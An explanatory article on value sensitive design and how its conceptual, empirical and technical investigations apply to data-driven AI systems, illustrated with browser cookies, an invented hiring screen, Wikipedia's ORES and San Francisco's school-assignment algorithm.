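# Value sensitive design for AI systems: how its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations work in practice

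## What value sensitive design is and what changes when behaviour is learned

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building human values such as privacy, fairness or safety into a technology during its design. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, mostly on information systems. Designers who use it combine three kinds of investigation: conceptual work on which values are at stake and what they mean, empirical work with the people concerned, and technical work on the system. The method developed around software whose rules a programmer had written. Many systems now learn their behaviour from data instead, and this affects what designers can find out from each investigation.

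### Where the method came from

*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces the method to a 1992 paper by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer design. That paper was conceptual and ended with a call for evidence of how people reason about moral questions. The phrase "value-sensitive design" appeared in print in 1996. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab. The 2019 book covers two decades of this work, describing 17 methods and reporting on applications in ten fields, including web browsers and waste water treatment.

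By the early 1990s, the personal computer, the internet and the web had brought computing out of universities and large companies into ordinary homes. Philosophers working on computer ethics were clarifying ideas such as privacy, and social scientists were studying how computer systems affected the organisations that adopted them, but neither group gave engineers much guidance on what to build. Researchers in two other fields did build systems, but mainly for the workplace. Those in computer-supported cooperative work made tools for teams, and those in participatory design, a largely Scandinavian movement, gave workers a say in the systems they would have to use. Friedman and her colleagues founded value sensitive design because they wanted an approach that would work for any value, technology or setting, and that engineers could use alongside their existing methods. They considered calling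 it "value-centered design" but decided against it because the name seemed to imply that values would dominate every other technical consideration.

This history comes from VSD's founders, but outsiders have praised the approach too. In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) call it the most principled attempt so far to design with human values in mind. They also find that machine-learning researchers often cite VSD but adopt only parts of it.

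### Values and the people who hold them

Friedman and Hendry define a value as something that matters to people in their lives, with a focus on ethics and morality. An earlier definition by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, did not state this focus and included friendship, morning tea and clean air. Some moral philosophers think the definition is too vague about which values should count, while some researchers who work with particular communities suspect it assumes that everyone's values are alike. Friedman and Hendry deliberately leave the matter open, so each project has to decide what "privacy" or "fairness" will mean.

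Value sensitive design considers the values of both direct stakeholders, who use or operate a system, and indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but live with its effects. In a hospital's record system, the doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders and the patients are indirect ones, although the patients may have the most to lose. One person can move between these roles. A police officer who drives a patrol car with a camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, and an indirect one when a colleague's camera films her on an evening walk. Friedman and Hendry single out one indirect role that matters a great deal for machine learning, the "human data point", meaning someone whose data a system records and who has no direct access to it. A person whom an algorithm scores for a loan or a job is usually in that position.

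Friedman and Hendry distinguish three sets of values in a project. Designers bring their own personal and professional values. The project explicitly supports certain values because its sponsors or stated goals commit it to them. Other stakeholders bring values that may differ from both. All three were present in UrbanSim, a simulation that Borning and others built to forecast how a city region would develop over twenty years or more. The team committed the project to fairness, accountability and democracy, while individual designers leaned towards environmental sustainability. The people who would argue over the forecasts cared about walkable neighbourhoods, property rights and room for business to expand, among other things. A simulation that favoured the designers' preferences would have undermined the project's commitment to democracy, so the team decided that the model should not favour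 or rule out any stakeholder's values in advance.

*About VSD*, the lab's short web summary, describes the second of these sets as the values "explicitly supported by the technology". This is slightly different from the values a project commits to, because a project can commit to fairness and still ship something unfair. When the behaviour is learned, the team may not notice.

### The three investigations in one case

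VSD was first tried in full on browser cookies. A cookie is a small record that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that it can recognise the visitor later. Cookies make shopping baskets and saved settings possible, but they also allow tracking. Friedman and colleagues quote figures for 2000 showing that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information did so without telling users or seeking their consent, while 88% of users wanted sites to ask. In 1999, Friedman and others, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, had begun a three-year project to see whether a browser could do better at informing users and seeking their consent.

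The team started with a conceptual investigation, which analyses who is affected, which values are at stake, what those values mean and where they conflict. The value here was informed consent, which the team broke into five conditions, drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for research on human subjects. Being informed requires disclosure of the likely benefits and harms, and comprehension of what the site disclosed. Consent requires voluntariness (nobody coerces the user), competence to decide, and agreement, meaning a clear chance to accept or decline and to withdraw later.

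A technical investigation examines the technology itself and takes two forms. In the first, designers study how an existing system helps or hinders a value. The team checked the major versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 against the five conditions for consent. Over those years, the browsers gained more options for refusing cookies and made cookies more visible. Yet a newly installed browser in 1999 still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, as in 1995, and neither browser provided information about the harm or benefit a given cookie might bring. By the definition of consent, a novice user was therefore no better off, although a count of features would have shown steady progress.

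In the second form, designers build something. The team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, so that a sidebar listed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

The empirical investigation came next. This kind of investigation studies what people value and do, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. The team tested the new browser with users as it developed. Friedman, who helped build the browser, and Hendry describe the results as largely positive, but the more useful finding was that asking for consent every time wore people down. Users who face many trivial requests may stop paying attention before an important one arrives, or start accepting and refusing by rote, so that their consent means little. The team therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction,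 to its definition. Users also wanted to know when and why a site meant to use a cookie, not just store one. When the team looked into this, it found limits in HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to communicate, that redesigning the browser alone could not remove.

The main purpose of the method is for the investigations to inform one another. Users' irritation changed the definition of a value, and a user's question exposed a limit in a protocol. The order of the investigations matters much less. Friedman and Hendry concede that the cookie project followed a fairly linear sequence, but they reject one published critique's claim that VSD must begin with conceptual work. Their projects with homeless young people began with empirical work, and one on mobile device security began with a technical investigation. Northeastern University's teaching guide, *Three Modes of Investigation*,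 starts with fieldwork and puts the conceptual step second, under the name "value investigation". *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) sums up VSD's attitude with the motto "progress, not perfection". Cookies illustrate this, since Friedman still wrote in the 2019 book that good solutions for informed consent online "remain elusive".

### How a data-driven product is made

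The cookie team could tell what the browser would do by reading its code and settings. A data-driven product's behaviour comes largely from data, so there are more steps between what its designers intend and what it does. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, illustrate these steps with an invented example in which a tax office wants software to pick out the declarations that deserve a closer look.

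The developers have to turn that wish into a prediction target, something a computer can learn to guess. The office's database has no "fraud" column, so they could instead predict whether an experienced official would have flagged the declaration, or whether an inspection confirmed fraud. Choosing between these targets already involves a value judgement. Simon and colleagues, following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, list the definition of the target as one of four places where bias can enter. The others are the training data, the selection of features (the facts about each case that the model uses) and proxies, which are harmless-looking facts that stand in for something else.

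Next the developers assemble training data from past declarations, each labelled with the right answer. If the labels are officials' past decisions, the model can learn the officials' prejudices along with their expertise. If the labels are confirmed frauds, the office knows the truth only about the declarations that officials chose to inspect, and the same prejudices affect that choice. The features might include the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, age and home address. Even if the developers leave out ethnicity, a postcode can act as a proxy for it.

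The developers then choose a type of model and an objective, which is a numerical measure of success. In Umbrello and van de Poel's example, the model is an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths so that the network scores as well as possible on the objective. If the objective counts only detected fraud, the network can score well even if its mistakes fall mainly on one group of taxpayers. Umbrello and van de Poel point out that developers can also include fairness in the objective, which would make a biased result much less likely.

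Models of this kind commonly produce a score, and somebody has to set the decision threshold, the score above which the office acts. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 declarations are fraudulent. With a low threshold, the office might catch 800 of them but also flag 5% of the honest ones, which is 4,950 people, so about 86% of those under inspection would have done nothing wrong. With a higher threshold on the same model, it might catch only 500 but flag only 990 honest people. The training data cannot determine how many honest people an office may bother in order to catch one more fraud, because that is a question about values.

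The best-known dispute in the field was about errors like these. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, raised false alarms more often for black defendants than for white defendants. The tool's maker used a different definition of fairness and replied that the predictions were about equally accurate for every group.

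The remaining steps look more like ordinary software development. Designers build an interface, and an official who sees only the word "inspect" will probably behave differently from one who sees a score with reasons. The office releases the product, collects the results, and periodically retrains the model on newer data, in which many of the labels come from cases the model selected.

For many products, the developer now starts from a general-purpose model that another company has trained on a broad body of text or images, and adapts it with written instructions, examples or further training. The developer still chooses the task and the interface, but the supplier chose the original data and objective, may disclose little about them, and can replace the model on its own schedule. A team doing VSD on such a product may therefore have no access to the data and training that produced much of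 its behaviour.

### Three difficulties

Conceptual and empirical work in value sensitive design often takes place before the system is built, on the assumption that designers can describe roughly what it will do and ask people about that. Such a description is harder to give when the system learns its behaviour. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that a learned system may acquire features its designers did not intend and could not have foreseen. Their tax office example is imaginary, so it illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

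Learned behaviour is also harder to inspect afterwards. The cookie team could find a bad default by looking at the settings, but nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows. That rule may be biased even if no such rule appears in the code or the list of features. Northeastern University's guide recommends auditing both the datasets and the trained models, which catches the biases that an auditor thinks to test for.

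Behaviour can also change after release. In 1996, Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "emergent bias", which appears in use when society's knowledge or values change or when the real users differ from those the designers imagined. Friedman and colleagues advised designers to keep systems flexible for that reason. In those cases, though, the software itself stayed the same until somebody rewrote it. Umbrello and van de Poel worry that a system that keeps learning may "disembody" the values its designers built into it, so they would extend VSD over the product's whole life. This concern applies most directly to systems that learn continuously. A model that is fixed between releases changes only when someone retrains or replaces it, but if a product is built on another company's model, the team that did the value work may not be the one making that change.

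## The conceptual investigation of stakeholders, values and conflicts

The cookie team knew from the start that it was designing for informed consent, but many teams have only a product idea and a general wish not to hurt anyone. In the conceptual investigation, they turn these into a short document, which they often write before interviewing anyone and correct later. Friedman and colleagues set out the steps in their survey of methods but warn that a simple checklist is not enough to guide the work.

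### From a product idea to a list of conflicts

The team first writes down what the project is committed to and who is designing it. The commitments may come from a funder or from public negotiation, and the team can later judge the product against them. Engineers are less used to describing themselves. One example comes from Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal, a project on recovery after mass violence. Its members published a paragraph that gave the professions of the American and Canadian researchers, described the experience of their Rwandan partners, and declared the work independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. If the designers' values differ a lot from the project's, the team may also need a safeguard. UrbanSim's designers held regular design reviews to keep their environmental leanings from overriding other values, such as economic development.

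The team next identifies the stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues advise teams to list as many indirect groups as they can. The team then gives priority to groups that the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is at stake, and to large groups that it affects only somewhat. It should define each group, test the definition on awkward cases, and record its reasons for leaving anyone out. Important groups can be hard to see from the user's perspective. In a project on a phone app for bus passengers, for example, the researchers' analysis identified the drivers as key indirect stakeholders.

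For each group, the team lists possible benefits and harms to individuals, society and the environment. Value scenarios, which are short stories about the product in wide use over a long period, help the team identify these effects. Czeskis and colleagues wrote about twenty of them for a study of apps that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, a father secretly installs such an app on his son's phone, learns a lot about the son's best friend, and wonders whether he is now spying on the friend too. The friend and his parents would not have appeared on a list of the app's users.

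Each benefit or harm involves one or more values. An invasion of privacy obviously concerns privacy, but a robot's companionship may involve its owner's psychological welfare and also raise questions of accountability and identity. The team then writes a few sentences for each important value, defining what it means in this project precisely enough to guide design. Friedman and colleagues suggest borrowing criteria for these definitions from philosophy, but note that designers would find a book-length discussion harder to use.

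Finally, the team records value tensions, which are conflicts between values or between stakeholders over a value. Friedman and colleagues recommend treating a tension as a constraint on the design and looking for solutions that satisfy both sides, although sometimes none exists. The solution may lie partly outside the software. When a large software company built a shared store of code and answers for its staff, reputation, privacy and awareness of colleagues' work conflicted. The design team combined technical features, such as anonymous posting, with management policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

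### The document for a hiring screen

Suppose a retailer plans to use a model to screen applications for 20 warehouse jobs and expects 2,000 applicants. The model was trained on the company's past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Contract workers labelled the skills and qualifications in the past applicants' CVs. The model will score every application, and recruiters will read only the top 200. A first draft of the conceptual investigation for this invented example could look like this.

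The project's stated commitments are to fill jobs faster and to give every applicant a fair chance of an interview. The designers are five engineers and a recruiter, none of whom has applied for warehouse work.

| Group | Role | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Direct | Less repetitive reading | Blame for scores they cannot explain | Accountability, autonomy |
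| Warehouse managers | Direct, if they see the scores | New staff sooner | A narrower range of recruits | Efficiency, trust |
| Rejected applicants | Usually indirect | A quick answer | A mistaken rejection, with no reason and nobody to ask | Fairness, explicability, courtesy |
| Past applicants and staff in the training data | Indirect | Probably none | Use of their records for a purpose they never agreed to | Privacy, informed consent |
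| Labellers | Indirect | Paid work | Low pay, and pressure to guess when a CV is unclear | Human welfare |
| Referees whom applicants name | Indirect | None | Storage of their details without their knowledge | Privacy |

The working definitions are more specific than the value names in the last column. For this project, fairness could mean that applicants who would do the job equally well have the same chance of reaching a recruiter, whatever their sex, ethnicity, age or disability. Explicability (being open to explanation) could mean that rejected applicants can find out in plain words what lowered their score and reach a person who can change the decision.

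Writing these down shows where they conflict. To check whether the screen treats ethnic groups alike, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which some would prefer to keep private. Detailed reasons for a rejection help honest applicants but also show others which phrases to copy into a CV. Having recruiters read 100 randomly chosen low-scoring applications would reveal some of the model's mistakes but take up some of the time the project was meant to save. The team can treat this last conflict as a constraint by deciding in advance how many extra applications recruiters will read.

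The rejected applicants deserve the most attention in this document. There will be 1,980 of them, and 1,800 will be rejected without a person reading their applications. They meet both of Friedman and colleagues' tests for priority, since the group is large and missing out on a job matters a great deal. They are also easy to forget, because the company will later see how its recruits perform but will learn nothing more about the people it turned away. Their role depends awkwardly on how they apply. Those who answer questions in the screen's own chat window are direct stakeholders and those whose CVs arrive through a job board are indirect ones, even though a mistaken rejection does both the same harm.

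### Why a general-purpose model leaves the list open

The retailer can finish its list of stakeholders because the screen has one task, but the supplier of a general-purpose model cannot. Its customers may use the model as a hiring screen, a homework tutor or a tool for summarising medical notes, and each use affects different people. The advice on priorities is also less useful, because almost every group would be strongly affected by some use of the model, and the people whose writing is in the training data may number in the hundreds of millions. The supplier also cannot say much about benefits and harms, because these depend on choices that customers make later, such as how many applications a recruiter reads.

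One partial remedy is to divide the work. The supplier can list the people the model affects however it is used, including those who wrote or labelled the training data and those the model may make false statements about. The retailer can list the people its own product affects. Some groups may still be missing from both lists, because the retailer may never learn who labelled the data and the supplier may not know that the hiring screen exists. Each company would then have to decide which groups to leave out and explain why. Friedman and colleagues write that VSD particularly needs new methods for setting aside some indirect stakeholders and justifying that decision.

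### Lists of values and values found in context

A team can derive its values from harms and benefits, as above, or start from a list. Friedman and her co-authors proposed thirteen values that matter in the design of information systems, all of which Umbrello and van de Poel list. Five concern people's control over their own lives: autonomy, privacy, informed consent, identity and the ownership of property. Another five concern how a system treats people: accountability, courtesy, trust, freedom from bias and usability for everyone. The other three are calmness, human welfare and environmental sustainability. Going through the list keeps a team from simply forgetting a value. It can also help engineers justify raising these values in a workplace that does not normally discuss them.

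There are now many lists of values specific to AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 policy documents on AI ethics in 2019 and found eleven shared themes, including transparency, fairness, privacy and solidarity. The European Union's expert group on AI chose four principles, which are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that the original thirteen values are not enough for AI, and the hiring screen example supports their argument because explicability is not one of the thirteen. But the older list includes courtesy, which probably matters to rejected applicants and is missing from both newer lists.

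Critics think that lists of values distort what designers see. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* draws on Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, who argued in 2009 that a team with a ready-made list projects its values onto the case, and that designers should discover values empirically instead. The same paper objects that published AI principles concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the good a product might do. Borning, one of VSD's founders, and Michael Muller addressed the problem of lists in a 2012 paper. A later survey by Friedman and colleagues, including Borning, cites that paper and concedes that any list is incomplete and that people can misuse one to favour its values over others that are equally important.

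Discovery in context can also fail. Umbrello and van de Poel point out that stakeholders may be unable to express an important value, that the team may overlook a crucial group, and that some of what people want has no ethical importance. For instance, recruiters at the retailer might ask for many improvements without mentioning the labellers.

Umbrello and van de Poel therefore combine values from three sources. The first is a set of social goals that the product should advance, for which they use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The second is a set of AI-specific principles, such as the four European principles, which supply values that the product must not violate. The third is the product's context, especially its stakeholders. For the hiring screen, these sources might yield decent work, fairness and courtesy respectively.

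Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the scheme with Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germany's public health institute collected health data from volunteers' phones and smartwatches in 2020. The social goal was good health, and the four European principles applied. The context raised further concerns. An employer or a transport company might demand that people use the app, which would make donating data much less voluntary. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and other experts warned that a tracing app could lead to stigma and give people a false sense of security. Umbrello and van de Poel admit that most of these concerns fit under values they had already identified. The context mainly showed what health and autonomy would require in practice. They applied the scheme after the app's launch and took the contextual concerns from public debate, so the example shows how to sort values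 but does not test whether a team would have found them in time.

### The missing ethical theory

Manders-Huits, and later Jacobs and Huldtgren, raised the more basic objection that VSD lacks an ethical theory. Without one, a team cannot tell a moral value from a mere preference or say which value should prevail. Warehouse managers may want recruits who "fit in", and applicants want an equal chance. Both matter to the people who hold them, and a stakeholder analysis will record both, but it gives no reason why the applicants' claim should count for more.

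Friedman and Hendry reply that VSD is open to any ethical theory and that the people in a project must determine what makes a value moral. People who disagree about philosophy can therefore use the method, but each team must answer the critics' question itself. VSD does have a practical rule for conflicts, called value dams and flows. The team drops any option that even a small share of stakeholders (in practice about 7–10%) strongly object to, then favours the remaining options that many people like. This protects minorities better than a majority vote would, but it still counts preferences, and someone has to decide whose objections to count.

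Umbrello and van de Poel offer a partial answer by treating the AI principles as minimum conditions that any acceptable design must meet, whatever its other benefits. Fairness is one of these conditions, so this approach would settle the dispute over recruits who "fit in", but it would not resolve a clash between fairness and the applicants' privacy, since both warrant protection.

Jacobs and Huldtgren suggest using "mid-level" theories, which are more concrete than a complete moral philosophy. Value-based engineering, a related method that informed an international standard on ethics in system design, instead uses three major theories directly. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do, and deontology holds that some duties apply whatever the consequences. Using all three should produce a fuller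 list of concerns, but they can disagree about what to do. A utilitarian might accept a few unfair rejections if the screen made hiring better overall, while many deontologists would refuse. The theories are therefore more useful for finding moral values than for ranking them.

### An experiment with three moral theories

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested whether utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology helped 71 master's students in information systems find values. Twelve students worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in teams, on a real telemedicine platform. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on expected technology, competitors and customers' needs. They then had six hours of teaching on the three theories and analysed the same product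 again. For utilitarianism, they listed the benefits and harms of widespread use for direct and indirect stakeholders. For virtue ethics, they asked how the product might change these stakeholders' characters. For deontology, they asked which of their own maxims it would support or undermine.

The students produced more than three times as many value ideas with the moral theories as with the roadmap, even though Bednar and Spiekermann credited any repeated idea to the roadmap. But other parts of the study favoured the theories. The ethical analysis always came second, after more teaching, and it asked for values three times, whereas the roadmap exercise asked for product ideas. The researchers chose roadmapping as their baseline because companies commonly use it. They did not compare the theories with an ordinary VSD stakeholder analysis, so the result does not show that adding moral theory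 to VSD would improve it.

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports 1,264 ideas about values or virtues in the students' ethical analyses, which the researchers sorted into 113 distinct values. Utilitarianism, which asks about benefits and harms as VSD teams already do, produced 583 of the ideas, virtue ethics 386 and deontology 295. Virtue ethics added more that was new, uncovering 44 of the 47 virtues on the researchers' list, such as the courage that a child might lose by always having a digital companion at hand. Deontology produced the highest share of ideas about intrinsic values, which are good in themselves, at 57% compared with 47% for utilitarianism.

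The students still left large gaps. About half of their ideas concerned the well-being of individuals, only 10.5% concerned social values, and almost none concerned the natural environment. They could have mentioned the energy that AI uses or the waste from electronic toys. They did not raise environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform or transparency for the teddy bear. The paper presents its findings as a case against relying on lists, and the students did find many values that the standard lists lack. But both missing values are among the eleven themes that Jobin and colleagues identified, so a quick check against that list at the end would have caught them.

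### Designers who use AI to design AI

Professional designers now often use generative AI to develop ideas for AI products. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 professional designers twenty minutes to invent an AI product for designers. Each participant chose one value from a list of ten and used a familiar tool such as ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers stress that this was not a VSD process, because nobody investigated stakeholders or weighed several values against one another.

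Most participants chose efficiency. The researchers think AI tools had narrowed participants' imagination, because such tools already serve efficiency best. But the participants picked their value before they began working with the tool, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Ordinary pressure at work could explain the choice just as well, and one designer mentioned fast deadlines and poorly allocated resources at the studio.

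Sixteen of the 18 participants then struggled to turn their value into concrete ideas, and 13 tended to accept the AI's early suggestions because these sounded technically expert and seemed to match the value. One participant who had chosen autonomy sketched a tool that checked designers' decisions against set standards but gave them no visible way to override it. Participants were better at noticing when something was wrong. One sensed that the AI's proposals offered users "the appearance of choice without real agency", but could not say exactly why. This fits Friedman and colleagues' recommendation that a team list harms and benefits before it names values.

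*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of materials that brings values and harms together. VSD's earlier Envisioning Cards offer 32 prompts about stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology might spread. The new toolkit has 24 cards, 14 on values a product should enable and 10 on values it should safeguard. It also includes a guide to eight things AI can do, such as detecting or forecasting, and a map on which designers place their ideas, with one value along each axis.

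The researchers first showed videos of an early version to 30 designers, who rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Many did not want to leave their usual design software. Twenty-one objected to sliders that scored a product on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the cards into FigJam, a shared online whiteboard that many designers use.

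Twelve designers then tried the new version for about 45 minutes each. One had sketched a study app that suggested breaks whenever it detected stress. After placing the card for autonomy beside another card, the designer realised that the feature took a choice away from students, and restructured the whole idea. Designers who reached the cards about harm within ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who reached them later. These figures are weak evidence that early warnings help, because the designers could use the materials in any order, and those who turned to harms early may have been more willing to change their plans anyway. Neither figure can be a simple average of whole numbers over twelve people or fewer, so the researchers must have adjusted or combined their counts. The study also had no comparison group working without the toolkit. Each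 designer worked alone on a product for students or city residents, and the study did not ask those groups whether the cards covered what mattered to them.

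## The empirical investigation of what people value

The conceptual document for the hiring screen is mostly guesswork about people the team has not met. In the empirical investigation, the team checks those guesses with the people concerned and often discovers values it had not thought of. Different methods reveal different things, so many projects use more than one.

### What each method yields

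In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer asks for a judgement and then for the reason behind it. For example, an interviewer might ask warehouse applicants whether it is all right for a company to reject people without anyone reading their applications. One applicant might say no because the software will make mistakes, and another because rejecting people this way is rude. The first objection is about fairness and the second is about courtesy, so a more accurate model would address only the first. Interviews take a lot of time, however, so studies that rely on them rarely include more than a few dozen people.

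The value scenarios from the conceptual work can also serve as interview material. People read the story and say what would bother them. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, proposed leaving the story unfinished for participants to complete. In one of their stories, two parents who are going back to work visit an online shop to order a robot nanny for their baby. The text breaks off after they copy their friends' settings and begin to change them. Shopping is familiar to everyone, and choosing the robot's features makes people say what they care about.

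Six volunteers and one group at a conference workshop tried these stories. In interviews, participants explained their choices, including which values they put first and which conflicted. When they wrote alone, they spent more effort on what happened to the family afterwards. The workshop group listed the features that the shop should offer, so its members did not have to agree on one robot. Some of the resulting values, such as accountability and trust, were already on VSD's standard list, while others, such as family traditions and the child's social development, came from the setting. In another story, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robots and migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice, and one solution was to keep human pickers for the most expensive varieties, which a questionnaire offering only the two options would not have recorded.

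Surveys can show how common a view is. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, which take priority over a user's requests. They first collected 1,309 prompts, some published by companies and others leaked or shared online, and sorted their contents into seven topics, such as safety and communication style. Each participant read real excerpts on three of the topics and, for each topic, chose up to five important values from a list of thirteen. Participants chose privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability most often, each more than half the time.

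The survey also found that about 89% of participants wanted at least some transparency about system prompts, even though 73% accepted that publishing them could create security risks. Only 27% wanted to see the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. While 79% wanted some influence over the prompts, only 8% wanted to edit them freely. For a designer, these figures suggest a settings page more than a blank text box. The ranking of values is less informative because participants could choose only from the list, so the survey could not have discovered anything like the family traditions in the nanny story.

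Interviews and surveys depend on what people say about themselves. Researchers who watch people at work or at home can also find habits that people don't think to mention. For private activities, a diary is a reasonable substitute for this kind of observation. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight young Korean Christians to keep a diary for two weeks. After praying, participants noted where they were, what they had prayed about, how they felt, which objects or apps they had used, and what an imaginary magical tool could have done to help. They wrote 113 entries in total, and the researchers based each person's final interview on that person's entries. For example, one participant had written about receiving a response to a prayer, so the interviewer could ask how she recognised a response.

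### From an answer to a value

Researchers identify values in such material by labelling passages and then grouping the labels, a process called coding. For example, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed a volunteer developer about software that helps Wikipedia editors remove bad edits within seconds. The developer worried about well-meaning people who are told almost immediately that their edit is gone, and suggested that "maybe those cases can be done later".

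A coder might give this passage two labels, "instant removal discourages well-meaning editors" and "a short delay does little harm". The first fits with other participants' remarks about welcoming newcomers, and together they suggest a value the researchers called positive engagement. But editors also want software to save them work, and quick removal helps with that, so the researchers recorded a tension between positive engagement and reducing effort. A designer can turn this tension into an answerable question about how long a poor but well-meant edit can stay on the page.

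Behaviour can be coded in much the same way. Kwon and colleagues inferred the value of self-reflection from diary writers who kept prayer journals and preferred to pray in secluded places. They also found the values of serenity, community and authenticity. By authenticity, participants meant sincerity and a genuine connection with God.

The inference is weaker when the material is less detailed. *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-minute workshop in which eight people wrote ideas on sticky notes and marked the most important ones. The researchers interpreted a note reading "Shame" as the value of emotional comfort, and another, "Is robot feedback even good?", as two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance. These readings are plausible, but the second note could equally express doubt about whether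 the robot works at all, and an interviewer could have asked the participant which was meant.

In all three studies, the researchers settled on the final values through discussion among themselves, so another team might have ended up with a somewhat different list. But Smith and colleagues did check theirs by posting a draft on a Wikipedia discussion page, where editors agreed that the values matched their own view of the community.

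### What Wikipedians wanted from ORES

The software in that study was ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, a machine-learning system that predicts whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging and how good an article is. It went online in 2015 and by 2020 supported 42 language editions. Volunteers and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, built its predictions into the tools that editors used, such as a list of recent changes that highlights suspicious edits.

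Smith and colleagues followed value-sensitive algorithm design (VSAD), a version of VSD for algorithms. One of them, Haiyi Zhu, had helped develop it while working on a tool for recruiting Wikipedia editors. They interviewed 16 people: four members of the Foundation's staff, an intern who had helped build ORES, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. One of the staff was Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES and co-authored the paper. He helped recruit participants but did not take part in the analysis or write up the results.

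The researchers expected the groups to want different things, and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between them. Participants converged on five values:

- The system should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia.
- Human judgement should have the final say.
- The tools should suit people who work in different ways.
- The system should encourage positive engagement with diverse groups of editors.
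- Both people and algorithms should be able to earn the community's trust.

Wikipedia editors preferred a system that flags too many edits to one that misses bad ones, because humans would check the results. They would want the opposite from a bot that removes edits by itself. The concern for different ways of working came partly from complaints about Huggle, a tool for finding and undoing bad edits. Huggle had no button for editing the page, so reviewers tended to remove edits that needed only a small correction.

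The conflicts were between the values, and one of the sharpest was over what information about an editor ORES should use. Halfaker had decided that it should not use warnings an editor had received, which he called "rap sheets". He estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits that reviewers had to check. He still thought the decision was right, but it bothered him. ORES did take into account whether an editor was registered and how experienced they were. Most poor edits come from new and unregistered users, so the model may have learned to rate the whole group's edits as worse.

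Halfaker also wanted other people to experiment with ORES. A developer on the Spanish Wikipedia built a bot that undid every edit that ORES scored as more likely than not to be vandalism. At that setting, the model was wrong 75% of the time. The bot ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off. The principle that "human judgement should have the final say" therefore includes giving people a way to stop such a bot.

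The evidence for agreement between groups is weaker than the evidence for conflicts between values. Smith and colleagues admit that newcomers were especially hard to recruit. Their only newcomer had made about 300 edits, and the most active editor had made 156,000. Earlier research had found that many newcomers left Wikipedia after software-assisted reviewers undid their first edits, so the people with the strongest reason to disagree with the experienced editors were no longer there to ask.

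The Wikimedia Foundation has since retired the original ORES service and moved to a newer platform for its models, Lift Wing.

### School places in San Francisco

Researchers can also use VSD to examine a system already in use. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, applied it to the algorithm that San Francisco's school district had used since 2011 to assign children to public schools. The algorithm does not learn from data. Families rank as many schools as they like, and schools give priority first to siblings of current pupils and then to children from areas with the lowest test scores. The district used a variant of top trading cycles. In the standard version, each child points to their favourite school that still has room, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the pointers form a closed loop, the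 children in it get the schools they pointed to, and the process repeats with the remaining children.

Economists like this method because it is strategy-proof, meaning a family cannot get a better result by lying about its preferences. The district hoped it would also reduce segregation. By 2018 schools had become more segregated, parents were frustrated, and the school board voted to replace the system.

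To find out what had gone wrong, Robertson and colleagues began with a conceptual investigation. They drew four values from the district's policy documents and used the economics literature to work out why people had expected the algorithm to support them. For the empirical part, they interviewed 13 parents, coded 128 posts by parents on the discussion site Reddit, and analysed the choices of all 4,594 kindergarten applicants in 2017. They found that the algorithm's support for each value depended on assumptions about families or schools that often did not hold.

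| Value | What the design assumed | What families found |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and simplicity | Families can find clear information, will accept a result once they understand it, and will not try to game the system | Scattered information, conflicting advice and a suspicion that other parents were gaming the system |
| Equity and diversity | Everyone can take part equally because anyone can apply anywhere | Barriers of time, language, money and transport |
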